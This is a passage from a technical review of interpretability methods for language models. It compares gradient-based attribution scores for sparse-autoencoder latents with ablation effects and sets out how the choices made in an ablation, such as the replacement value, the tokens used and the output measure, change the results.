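An association score can still happen to predict effects, and Andrylie and colleagues tested this for their language-specific latents in Llama-3.2-1B. For one language at a time, they suppressed all its latents in every layer by subtracting, at every token, each latent's decoder direction scaled by 0.2 times its maximum activation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose mainly in the targeted language. When they suppressed latents shared by all 15 languages to the same degree, perplexity rose by 2–8% in every language. So the latents, as groups, tended to affect prediction in the languages where they fired.

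The effects on a reasoning task followed a different pattern. On XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, suppressing the Japanese latents in every layer lowered English accuracy from 81% to 52%, close to guessing. Suppressing the French latents left French accuracy unchanged at 65%. The drop in English is hard to reconcile with the small effects on perplexity outside the targeted language. When the researchers edited only layers 3 to 13, accuracy changed little in most cases.

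These experiments edited many latents at once, so they can't show whether a lower-entropy latent has a more selective effect than a higher-entropy one. The edits were also a fixed size, whereas ablating the Japanese latents would change very little on English text, where they rarely fire. The drop in English accuracy may therefore reflect the size of the edit more than what those latents normally do in English.

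## How well do gradient scores predict the effect of removing a feature?

Ablation measures the exact effect of removing a latent, but it takes a forward pass for every latent. Attribution instead estimates the effect from the slope of the output with respect to the latent at the model's current activations. This estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the latent, but it can be wrong by a factor of a thousand if the relationship is curved.

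### From a Taylor expansion to a score for every latent

Let M be the chosen output measure, such as the logit of one token, and let x be the model's activity on one token at the SAE's layer. Zero-ablating latent i subtracts its contribution, so

effect of removal = M(x − z_i d_i) − M(x)

The gradient, g, is the vector of slopes of M, one for each coordinate of x. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that these slopes stay constant near x. A change v in the activity then changes M by the sum of each coordinate's slope times its change:

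M(x + v) − M(x) ≈ g · v

Substituting v = −z_i d_i gives

effect of removal ≈ −z_i × (g · d_i)

g · d_i is the slope of the output along the latent's decoder direction, and −z_i is the change in activation when the latent is set to zero. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and treat z_i × (g · d_i) as the latent's estimated contribution. For mean-ablation, the change is the latent's average activation minus z_i. For patching, it is the latent's activation on the other prompt minus z_i, and researchers call this version attribution patching.

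In the toy model from the first section, the logit was 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second, so g = (0.8, −0.6). Latent C fired at 5 with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), so g · d = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Attribution therefore predicts that removing C has no effect. This prediction is exactly right because the toy logit is a linear function of the activity.

One backward pass covers the whole dictionary because g does not depend on i. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the SAE's layer, producing all the slopes at once for every token in the prompt. Each latent then needs only one dot product. Gemma-2-2B's activity has 2,304 dimensions, so scoring 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly two billion for a forward pass.

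The saving is larger for bigger dictionaries. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with two million latents. Their output measure is the loss on a completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. They estimate how much the loss would rise if the activity along each decoder direction returned to its average:

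δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((x − x̄) · d_i)

Here x̄ is the average activity over many prompts. For simplicity, the formula ignores the encoder and uses the projection of x onto the decoder direction instead of the latent's activation. The two can differ considerably. In the toy model, latent A does not fire on x = (3.8, 3.4), but the projection of x onto A is 3.8. If the average activity were zero, the formula would give A a score of size 3.04 for the toy logit, although ablating A changes nothing. The formula estimates the effect of removing a direction, so several overlapping latents can each get credit for the same activity.

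### What could change the output and what did

The slope g · d_i predicts the effect of adding a small amount of the latent, whether or not it is active. Attribution also accounts for the activation. On the toy input, the slopes are 0.8 for A, −0.6 for B and 0 for C. All three attributions are zero, because A and B do not fire and C's slope is zero. Both sets of numbers are right, since the slopes predict the effect of adding a latent and the attributions predict the effect of removing it.

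Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding latents that could steer a model toward a completion, and attribution for finding latents that contributed to it. They suggest computing attribution on completions the model itself sampled. If the text came from somewhere else, the model's active latents may have had little to do with producing it.

The score is multiplied by the latent's activation, so the activation has a large influence on it. Sarkar and Deka replaced parts of a 16,384-latent SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and kept the score cutoff that 328 of the original latents had exceeded. With random decoder directions, 225 latents still exceeded it. With the trained directions but a random encoder, almost every latent fired, and 3,040 exceeded it. A high score requires only that the latent is active and that the output has some slope along its direction, so it is not evidence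 that the latent is a meaningful unit.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average signed or absolute attributions over prompts. A latent that raises a logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average attribution of 0 but an average absolute attribution of 1. Sarkar and Deka average absolute values, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the sign.

### When the output has saturated

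Suppose a latent contributes 4·tanh(z) to a logit, where z is its activation. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and levels off close to 1. At z = 5 the contribution is 4.0, but the slope has fallen to 4 × (1 − tanh²(5)), or about 0.0007. Gradient times activation is then about 0.004, while removing the latent lowers the logit by 4.0, so the gradient score underestimates the effect of removal by a factor of about 1,100.

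The opposite error occurs when the output responds only above some threshold. In the table below, three hypothetical latents all fire at 5.

| Contribution to the logit | Slope at z = 5 | Gradient times activation | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·tanh(z) | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| 0.1·z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z − 4 if z is above 4, otherwise 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Attribution ranks the saturated latent last, although removing it has the largest effect. Overestimates do less harm in practice than underestimates like this one. A researcher who ablates the top-ranked latents will discover the overestimates, but may never test a saturated latent because it is ranked too low.

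This can happen in several places in real models. Attention weights, which determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token, level off once one token has nearly all the weight. The probability of a next token also levels off as it approaches 1.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the current activation with the average slope between a baseline and that activation. With a baseline of zero and only latent i changing, the score is

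IG_i = z_i × (average slope along d_i as the activation goes from 0 to z_i)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope times the distance is the total change, so this score equals the effect of removing the latent. In practice, researchers approximate the average slope from a few points. For the saturated latent, the slopes at z = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 3.146, 0.723, 0.106, 0.015 and 0.002. Each point represents a stretch of length 1, so the estimate is the sum of the slopes, 3.99. Nearly all of it comes from the first two points, which are far from the latent's actual activation.

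Integrated gradients computed for one component at a time take more compute than the direct patching they approximate. Each component, such as a latent, needs its own set of points, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate the compute needed for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that move information between tokens. Ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching every head directly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

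A version that needs less compute moves all latents from their baselines to their activations together, so ten interpolation points take ten passes for the whole dictionary. However, it no longer estimates the effect of removing one latent. Suppose two latents both fire at 5 and jointly contribute 4·tanh(z_1 + z_2). Removing either one lowers this contribution by less than 0.001, because the other keeps the tanh saturated. This version gives each latent a score of 2.0, half the drop from removing both.

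### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep one more term of the Taylor expansion:

M(x + v) − M(x) ≈ g · v + ½ vᵀHv

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change with the activity. For Gemma-2-2B, H has over five million entries per token, but the correction needs only the product Hv. A second backward pass, through the calculation of g · v, gives this product without computing H. On GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the corrected estimates took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution.

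For latent i, the correction is ½ z_i² (d_iᵀHd_i). Unlike g, Hd_i differs for each latent, so computing the correction exactly takes an extra backward pass per latent. Removing the latent and running the model forward takes less computation. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that changes all components together and then extracts a correction for each, but those corrections include interactions between components. Integrated gradients has the same problem when all latents move together.

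Earlier corrections to gradient scores used the curvature of a component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature across three model families, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting neurons' scores with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. An edit along a latent's decoder direction changes the model's activations directly, so for latents all the relevant curvature comes from the later parts of the model.

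Their main tests compared estimates for attention heads with the results of actual patching. In the names task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and the patched activations come from a prompt with a name swapped. In the facts task, they come from a prompt with one random token replaced. The errors below are averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

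| Model and task | Plain attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang explain that the estimate overshot because the change in activity was too large for a curve fitted at the starting point. The five-step version splits the change into five parts and fits a new curve at the start of each.

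Deep saturation causes a similar difficulty. For the latent that contributes 4·tanh(z), the one-step correction raises the estimated effect of removal from 0.004 to only 0.022, because almost nothing about the function's steepness near zero can be inferred from the plateau. Five steps bring the estimate to 3.6, still 10% too low.

Curvature may not explain all the remaining error. In theory, integrated gradients for a single head converge on the patching effect as the number of points grows. But on the Pythia-410M names task, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, which suggests that the estimates and the patching measurements differ in some other way.

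The correction improved the sizes of the estimates more than their order. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 in the names task, Kendall's tau between attribution and patching was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings and, like Spearman's correlation, runs from −1 to 1. Individual heads still changed rank. For example, attribution underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while patching ranked it 7th. The correction raised it to 12th.

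Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and flag the estimate as unreliable if the ratio is large. The ratio is 5.0 for the saturated latent, so its estimate is correctly flagged even though the one-step correction cannot repair it. In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

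### Accuracy checks on SAE latents

Latents may be easier to score than heads. Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 24,576 latents at layers 5 and 9, using 50 prompts from the names task. About 2,500 latents per layer had a measurable patching effect. For these, plain attribution had a linear correlation with patching of 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The second-order correction removed over 80% of the already very small error. A single latent often accounts for only a small part of the activity, and the first-order estimate works best for small changes. However, a high linear correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking, because a few latents with large effects can bring it close to 1 even if many of the others are out of order.

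Sarkar and Deka instead measured rank correlation on 1,000 randomly chosen latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Attribution had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.86), rising above 0.95 among the top 5% of latents by attribution. Among these top latents, its correlation with zero-ablation was only 0.36 (p = 0.01), and its correlation with mean-ablation was 0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero.

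The number of latents in the two ablation comparisons is not given, but a correlation of 0.36 with a p-value of 0.01 would imply about 50. With 50 latents, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.09 to 0.58 for zero-ablation and from −0.09 to 0.45 for mean-ablation. These intervals would overlap too much to show whether attribution predicts zero-ablation or mean-ablation better. But both would lie well below 0.84, so the weaker agreement with ablation is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

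The reason for the gap is unclear, since most latents are inactive on most tokens, and patching in an activation from another prompt therefore often sets the latent to zero. The output measure may be part of the explanation. Sarkar and Deka use KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the edited and unedited distributions are the same. Its slope at the unedited run is therefore also zero, so a first-order estimate from that point would score every latent as zero. Their general formula multiplies the difference between two runs by the gradient at one of them. This suits patching, which moves the model between the runs, but the same gradient may poorly predict the effect of removing a latent.

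It is also not entirely clear what the 0.84 refers to. The paper describes it as a comparison with exact activation patching, but the accompanying data page, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026), lists it as a comparison with exact ablation. "Ablation" may just be a loose term on the data page, since the paper reports separate figures for ablation.

In another check, Sarkar and Deka looked for 56 latents that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70m. On prompts for that task, the top 1% of the attribution ranking contained 24 of the 56, the top 2% contained 43 and the top 5% contained 55. On general text, attribution recovered only 4% of them, so a gradient ranking can depend heavily on the prompts. However, the check provides little evidence about how well gradient scores predict the effect of removal, because Marks and colleagues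 had used gradient estimates to find the 56 latents.

### Scores that explain a probe

Attribution methods can produce similar rankings without those rankings being accurate. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed tested whether agreement between methods indicates accuracy, using a dictionary at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small neural network as a probe to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative from the activations of the 116 latents that passed the filter described earlier. They then scored each latent's contribution to the probe's output with integrated gradients, gradient times input, and SHAP, which is based on a latent's average contribution across different combinations of the other latents. Both gradient methods used average activations as the baseline.

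Across the 116 latents, the rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between gradient times input and SHAP. To measure each latent's actual effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised its activation on the last token and recorded the change in the gap between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.28 with both SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 with gradient times input, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the change.

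Those tests used steering, but Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated latents in 100 individual sentences. Among the latents that fired, the rank correlation between SHAP scores for the same sentence and the size of the ablation effect averaged 0.08 for the neural-network probe and 0.20 for a linear probe. Including latents that did not fire raised these figures to 0.35 and 0.41. Removing an inactive latent never has any effect, so a score can look accurate just by separating active from inactive latents. Another ablation test used averages over the whole dataset but covered only 20 latents, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.44.

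SHAP scores agreed better with ablation effects when the researchers added a known cause. When they appended a short clause with a sentiment word to neutral sentences, the correlation was 0.54. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it was 0.25. Deleting a word switches off the latents that responded to it, so attribution has less to detect in the edited sentence.

The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. All three methods reduce to the probe's weight times the difference between a latent's activation and its average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this difference over 2,000 sentences, taking the latent's average activation from 100 other sentences in the same dataset. Because both samples came from the same dataset, the difference averages close to zero, and the sign of the final score depends largely on which sentences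 were in each sample. The probe's weight alone had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the steering effects.

A more basic limit is that the scores describe the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. The probe could rely entirely on a latent that has no effect on GPT-2's later layers, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could be wrong about GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on GPT-2 to find out whether a latent matters to the language model, not just the probe. But we can't tell from their results how well GPT-2's own gradients predict the effects of editing its latents. Testing that would require the gradient of the gap between the "wonderful" and "awful" logits, which takes one backward pass per sentence.

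## How much does an ablation score depend on how the ablation is done?

A latent's ablation effect depends on what value replaces the activation, at which tokens, and how the researcher measures the change in the output. Even so, researchers often judge gradient scores by how well they match ablation, as if each latent had a single true ablation effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because, unlike steering, it has no strength to tune. But ablation has other settings, and some of them can reverse a result.

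### The replacement value

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation are common choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes others for whole model components. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt, and optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that gives the lowest loss.

These methods make very different edits to a latent that rarely fires. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of tokens, always with an activation of 5, so its average activation is 0.5.

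| Replacement | Change where the latent fires | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | None |
| Average | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Value from a random token | −5 in 90% of cases, otherwise none | +5 in 10% of cases, otherwise none |
| Value from a random token where the latent fires, used only where it already fires | None | None |

Mean-ablation makes this latent weakly active at the 90% of tokens where it was inactive in the original run. Guo and colleagues' formulas show that mean-ablation edits these tokens while zero-ablation leaves them unchanged, so part of the effect measured with mean-ablation can come from them.

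Delisle and Tan tested the rule in the last row alongside zero- and mean-ablation. The latent in the example would score zero under this rule however much the model relied on it, because the replacement is always another 5. The rule tests whether the model uses the activation's strength, not whether it needs the latent to fire. In GPT-2, the choice of ablation changed which latents ranked highest. Under this rule, 83.0% of the top 50 had a match in a dictionary from another seed, compared with 5.5% under zero-ablation and 4.0% under mean-ablation.

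The replacement value also matters when researchers ablate other parts of a model to explain a latent. In one small experiment, an independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that fires on the second occurrence of a word or phrase. To find which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6. Replacing head 3's output with its average instead raised the activation by 7%. Head 2 had the largest effect under mean-ablation, raising the activation by 14%, though it had almost no effect under zero-ablation.

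This example comes from one latent in one layer. It probably overstates the problem for ablating latents themselves, since zero is an ordinary value for a latent but not for an attention head's output.

### The reconstruction error

Researchers can subtract a latent's contribution either from the model's full activity, which keeps the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or from the SAE's reconstruction alone. In the toy model from the first section, the logit is 1.0 on the full activity and stays at 1.0 when latent C is subtracted. On the reconstruction, (3, 4), the logit is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 and stays at 0 when C is subtracted, so C has no effect by either method.

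Comparing the original run with a run on the reconstruction without C would instead show a drop from 1.0 to 0, caused entirely by discarding the error.

The two valid methods agree here because the toy logit is linear. In a real model they can differ, because the later layers receive different inputs under each method. Guo and colleagues keep the reconstruction error, while Delisle and Tan compare two runs that both use the reconstruction without it. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even where both use zero-ablation on the same model.

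### The token where a latent fires hardest

Some studies ablate a latent at every token, and others at only one. Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and examined 548 latent-task pairs in which zero-ablating the latent throughout the prompt had a non-negligible estimated effect. In 213 of these pairs, the latent never fired at the final position, so zero-ablating it only there would have given a score of zero.

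Researchers often measure a latent's ablation effect at the token where it activates most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. Two SAEs can have nearly the same latent but assign it different activations, so its peak falls on different tokens. A researcher who compares the two ablation effects may then think a difference comes from the SAEs when it comes from the text.

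To separate the two, Noël trained six SAEs on the same 12 million tokens and from the same starting point, so that a given latent began with the same direction in each. One was the standard version. Of the other five, one had a lower learning rate, one allowed half as many active latents per token, one was trained on the text in a different order, and two had decoder directions that could move only slightly from their random starting values. Noël then subtracted each latent's contribution at selected tokens and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after.

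Two of these dictionaries had the same peak token for a latent in only 13.9% of cases on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-2-2B, picking at random among the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5%, so the agreement is above chance but low. As the evaluation set grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% on Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% on Gemma-3-1B, because a larger sample has more candidate tokens.

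Noël then remeasured the same latents at tokens where they fired in all six dictionaries, to find what share of the variance in ablation effects came from latents having different effects in different dictionaries. A reader would normally interpret this share as disagreement between dictionaries.

| Model | Latents compared | Each dictionary at its own peak tokens | All dictionaries at shared tokens |
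|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means Noël could not distinguish the disagreement from zero. In an earlier draft, Noël had concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, but withdrew that conclusion after this test.

The result is more secure for Gemma-2-2B than for Gemma-3-1B. Noël's rule for choosing shared tokens favoured those where the latent activated strongly in all six dictionaries, which could have reduced the disagreement. A second rule drew on each dictionary's own peak tokens, including some where the latent activated only weakly in the others. The figure for Gemma-2-2B was still 0.0%, but for Gemma-3-1B it rose to 6.3%. Both rules exclude latents that rarely fire at the same tokens in all six dictionaries, and the choice of token matters most for those latents.

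The disagreement about peak tokens also appears in large public dictionaries, so it is not limited to the atypical case of six small SAEs with a common starting point. Noël matched latents between six Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by the similarity of their decoder directions. Between 30% and 48% of matched latents had the same peak token, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even among latents with almost identical directions, only about 60% did. These dictionaries began from different starting points, so Noël could not use them to test whether shared tokens remove the disagreement.

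The choice of token affects ablation scores even within a single dictionary. In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, with up to six tokens per latent, Noël found that 67.4% of the variance in ablation effects came from differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary. Only 16.9% came from consistent differences between latents. A ranking based on one token per latent therefore mostly reflects which tokens were chosen. A token's position and the strength of the latent's activation there together explained just 0.5% of the variation between tokens, so there is no simple correction. The practical remedy is to average over many tokens.

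### Larger edits and special tokens

Ablating a latent that fires strongly changes the model's activity more than ablating one that fires weakly. In Noël's data, the median length of the edit was 3.6 for the rarest-firing tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. Noël compared the rarest tenth in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. Measured by raw KL divergence, the typical effect of the trained latents was 0.68 times that of the untrained ones. When Noël divided each effect by the length of the edit, the ratio rose to 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant, though the groups had only 40 and 35 latents.

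Raw KL divergence measures how much the model's output changes when the latent is removed, while dividing it by the edit's length gives something closer to a measure of how sensitive the model is to that direction. The divided score is imperfect because, for small edits, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the edit's length. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the divergence, and so doubles the divided score.

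Special tokens can distort any average that includes them. A model's activations are unusually large on the token that marks the beginning of a text, and SAEs often reconstruct them badly. When Noël included that token, the share of variance explained by one Gemma Scope dictionary fell from 0.863 to −3.5, which is much worse than always predicting the average activation. This result measures reconstruction, so it doesn't show that special tokens reverse a ranking by ablation effect, although Noël presents including them as another choice that can reverse a comparison.

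### The output measure

Suppose removing a latent lowers every logit by 1. A score based on one token's logit measures a drop of 1, but the KL divergence is zero, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. KL divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether ablation made a particular token more or less likely. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablation made the model's original top prediction more likely.

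Noël computed four measures from the same runs on 1,500 latents and correlated each with how directly a latent's decoder direction feeds into the logits. The rank correlation was 0.33 for KL divergence divided by edit length, 0.30 for raw KL divergence, 0.23 for the size of the change in the top token's probability, and 0.10 for whether the top token changed. Ranking by KL divergence therefore favours latents that act directly on the logits more than ranking by changed predictions does. Some of the gap may be noise, because ablation changed the top token in at most 11% of cases.

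An ablation score also depends on which later tokens researchers include. In Gemma-2-2B, Noël found that the KL divergence three tokens after the edit was 0.38 times the divergence at the edited token for latents in layer 5, but only 0.02 times for latents in layer 24. Measuring only at the edited token would therefore miss much more of the effect of early latents than of late ones, because early latents can still affect later tokens through the remaining attention layers.

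A measure can also leave out the size of the effect. Gao and colleagues ablated latents in GPT-2 small and measured how widely the effect spread over the logits of all possible next tokens, at the edited token and at later ones. An equal change to every logit would score 100%. Latents scored 10–14%, compared with 60% for individual coordinates of the model's activations. They wanted latents with narrow effects, so a latent that slightly changes one logit would do better on their measure than one that greatly changes thousands.

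### Redundancy and compensation

Ablating one latent can have little effect if another carries the same information. One latent in one dictionary may correspond to several in another, so ablating only the closest match may not reproduce the original effect. When comparing two dictionaries, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore also includes replacements built from several latents.

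Noël looked for signs of such redundancy in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Latents with a close duplicate had slightly larger effects (rank correlation 0.22), when they should have had smaller ones if near-duplicates compensated for each other. Similar decoder directions may therefore be a poor guide to which latents can substitute for each other.

Later layers can also make up for a missing latent. Suppose a latent adds 3 to a logit, and a later layer adds 2.5 whenever that contribution is missing. Ablating the latent then lowers the logit by only 0.5. If the researcher holds the later layers at their original outputs, the logit drops by 3. The 0.5 is how much the model loses without the latent, and the 3 is how much the latent itself contributed.

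Removing several latents together reveals redundancy within the group, but the joint effect can be smaller than the individual effects suggest if the latents' contributions cancel. For example, if two latents contribute (1, 5) and (1, −5), removing either one changes the total by a vector of squared length 26, while removing both changes it by a vector of squared length 4.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in GPT-2. Ablating the top 50 latents one at a time raised the model's loss by amounts that add up to 4.8 nats. Ablating 455 latents together, all aligned with the direction that dominates GPT-2's activity, raised it by only 2.4 nats.

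In Qwen-2.5-7B, the totals for the top 50 latents were almost equal, at 5.5 nats for the separate ablations and 5.7 for the joint one, but they came from different parts of the activity. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution along the dominant direction, the total was 0.3 nats for the separate ablations and 4.4 for the joint one. The individual scores therefore barely reflected the group's role in supplying the dominant direction.

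### What to report with an ablation score

Noël proposes four rules for reporting ablation effects:

- State which tokens the researcher used and how many per latent.
- Divide each effect by the length of the edit.
- Exclude special tokens before averaging, and check that the share of variance explained is as high as expected.
- Give a range of results across different ways of training the dictionary, instead of a single comparison.

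The last rule comes from comparing the standard SAE with the two whose decoder directions could barely move. The standard SAE's latents had effects 1.11 times as large as those in one restricted SAE, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.36 times as large as those in the other. Other differences in training widened the range of ratios to between 1.01 and 2.30.

Noël also recommends reporting how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour, how directly latents feed into the logits, how the researcher sampled the latents, and how often ablation changes the top prediction. Averages need particular care because a few latents dominate them. In nine Gemma Scope dictionaries, the top 5% of sampled latents accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

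The rule about tokens has the strongest support. Dividing by edit length is more debatable, since someone who wants to know what a model loses without a latent needs the raw effect. Reporting both the raw and the divided effect would avoid the problem.

### Are single-token latents necessary?

Some latents fire almost only on one word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used these latents to compare SAEs because they are easy to match. Two latents correspond if they fire on the same word. The researchers found candidates by looking for decoder directions close to one word's input embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. They then subtracted each latent's contribution and recorded the change in that word's logit, averaged over all tokens where the latent fired. Noël's survey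 of five papers lists this paper among those that do not report where they measured, but the paper does state this averaging rule.

The tests covered 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE family. Gemma Scope SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU), BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Llama Scope is a public suite for Llama-3.1-8B. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating single-token latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength.

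| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in the word's logit | Latents whose word kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
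| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Cho and colleagues describe these latents as causally necessary, but outside Llama-3.1-8B the typical effect of ablating them is tiny. The measure is also an odd test of necessity. A latent for "Manhattan" fires after the model has read that word and must predict the next one, so ablating it can lower the logit for a second "Manhattan" without making that prediction any worse.

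The researchers chose latents whose directions resemble a word's embedding, and this resemblance might by itself explain why removing them affects that word. To test this, they compared the single-token latents with other latents aligned as closely as possible with the embedding. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests, but close matches were rare. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison latents produced an average drop of 1.3, against 1.9 for the single-token latents, so alignment may account for much of the effect there.

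#### Layer depth

In Gemma-2-2B, ablation in the last quarter of layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablation in the first quarter. Early ablations disrupted later layers more, which is consistent with Noël's finding that early edits affect later tokens more. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the average drop in the logit was largest in layer 1, at 1.8, and had shrunk to 0.1 by layer 30.

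#### SAE family

The last column of the table measures redundancy. Cho and colleagues converted the activity at the ablated layer directly into logits and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its original value. Llama Scope latents appear highly redundant by this measure, although in Llama-3.1-8B they also had by far the largest effect on the final logit. The same latents can look essential or dispensable depending on the output measure. The researchers checked the rank before any later layer had acted, so the result cannot reflect compensation by later layers.

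Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to how each family's SAEs were trained, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models, so the contrast could come from the models instead. Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence. Across 627 pairs of latents for the same word in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, ablation lowered the word's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK and 196 with Gemma Scope. The gap can be much wider for individual words. For example, ablating a latent for "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered its logit by 2.72 with one SAE and 0.38 with the other.

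Sparsity explains some of these differences. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues tested TopK SAEs that allowed between 25 and 100 active latents per token. The logit dropped by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents and 0.036 with 100, presumably because each latent carries more of the activity when fewer can fire. Noël gives the same explanation for the large effects in the dictionary that allowed half as many active latents. With JumpReLU SAEs, however, the drop was about 0.04 at every sparsity level. An ablation score can therefore rise because the SAE is sparser, even though the language model is unchanged.

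Noël could not reproduce the reported share of single-token latents. Using the published criteria on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and about four times as much text, Noël found a share only 41–44% as large. The cause is unknown. Noël does not dispute the ablation results or the trend with depth in Gemma-2-9B, but anyone repeating the experiment might ablate a different set of latents.

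## Why do the rankings disagree?

Suppose a dictionary has five latents, each with a decoder direction of length 1, and a researcher scores them on four equally common kinds of prompt. Latents A, B, D and E each fire equally often on all four kinds, while C fires on only one. In the table, z is a latent's activation. The norm, gradient and ablation columns are averages over all tokens, and latents with lower entropy rank higher.

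| Latent | When it fires | Contribution to the output | Norm | Frequency | Entropy | Gradient times activation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of tokens, at 20 | None | 2.0 | 10% | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% of tokens, at 1 | 0.1·z | 0.9 | 90% | 1.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 1% of tokens, at 5 | 0.2·z | 0.05 | 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 20% of tokens, at 4 | 0.5·z | 0.8 | 20% | 1.39 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
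| E | 20% of tokens, at 5 | 4·tanh(z) | 1.0 | 20% | 1.39 | 0.0007 | 0.8 |

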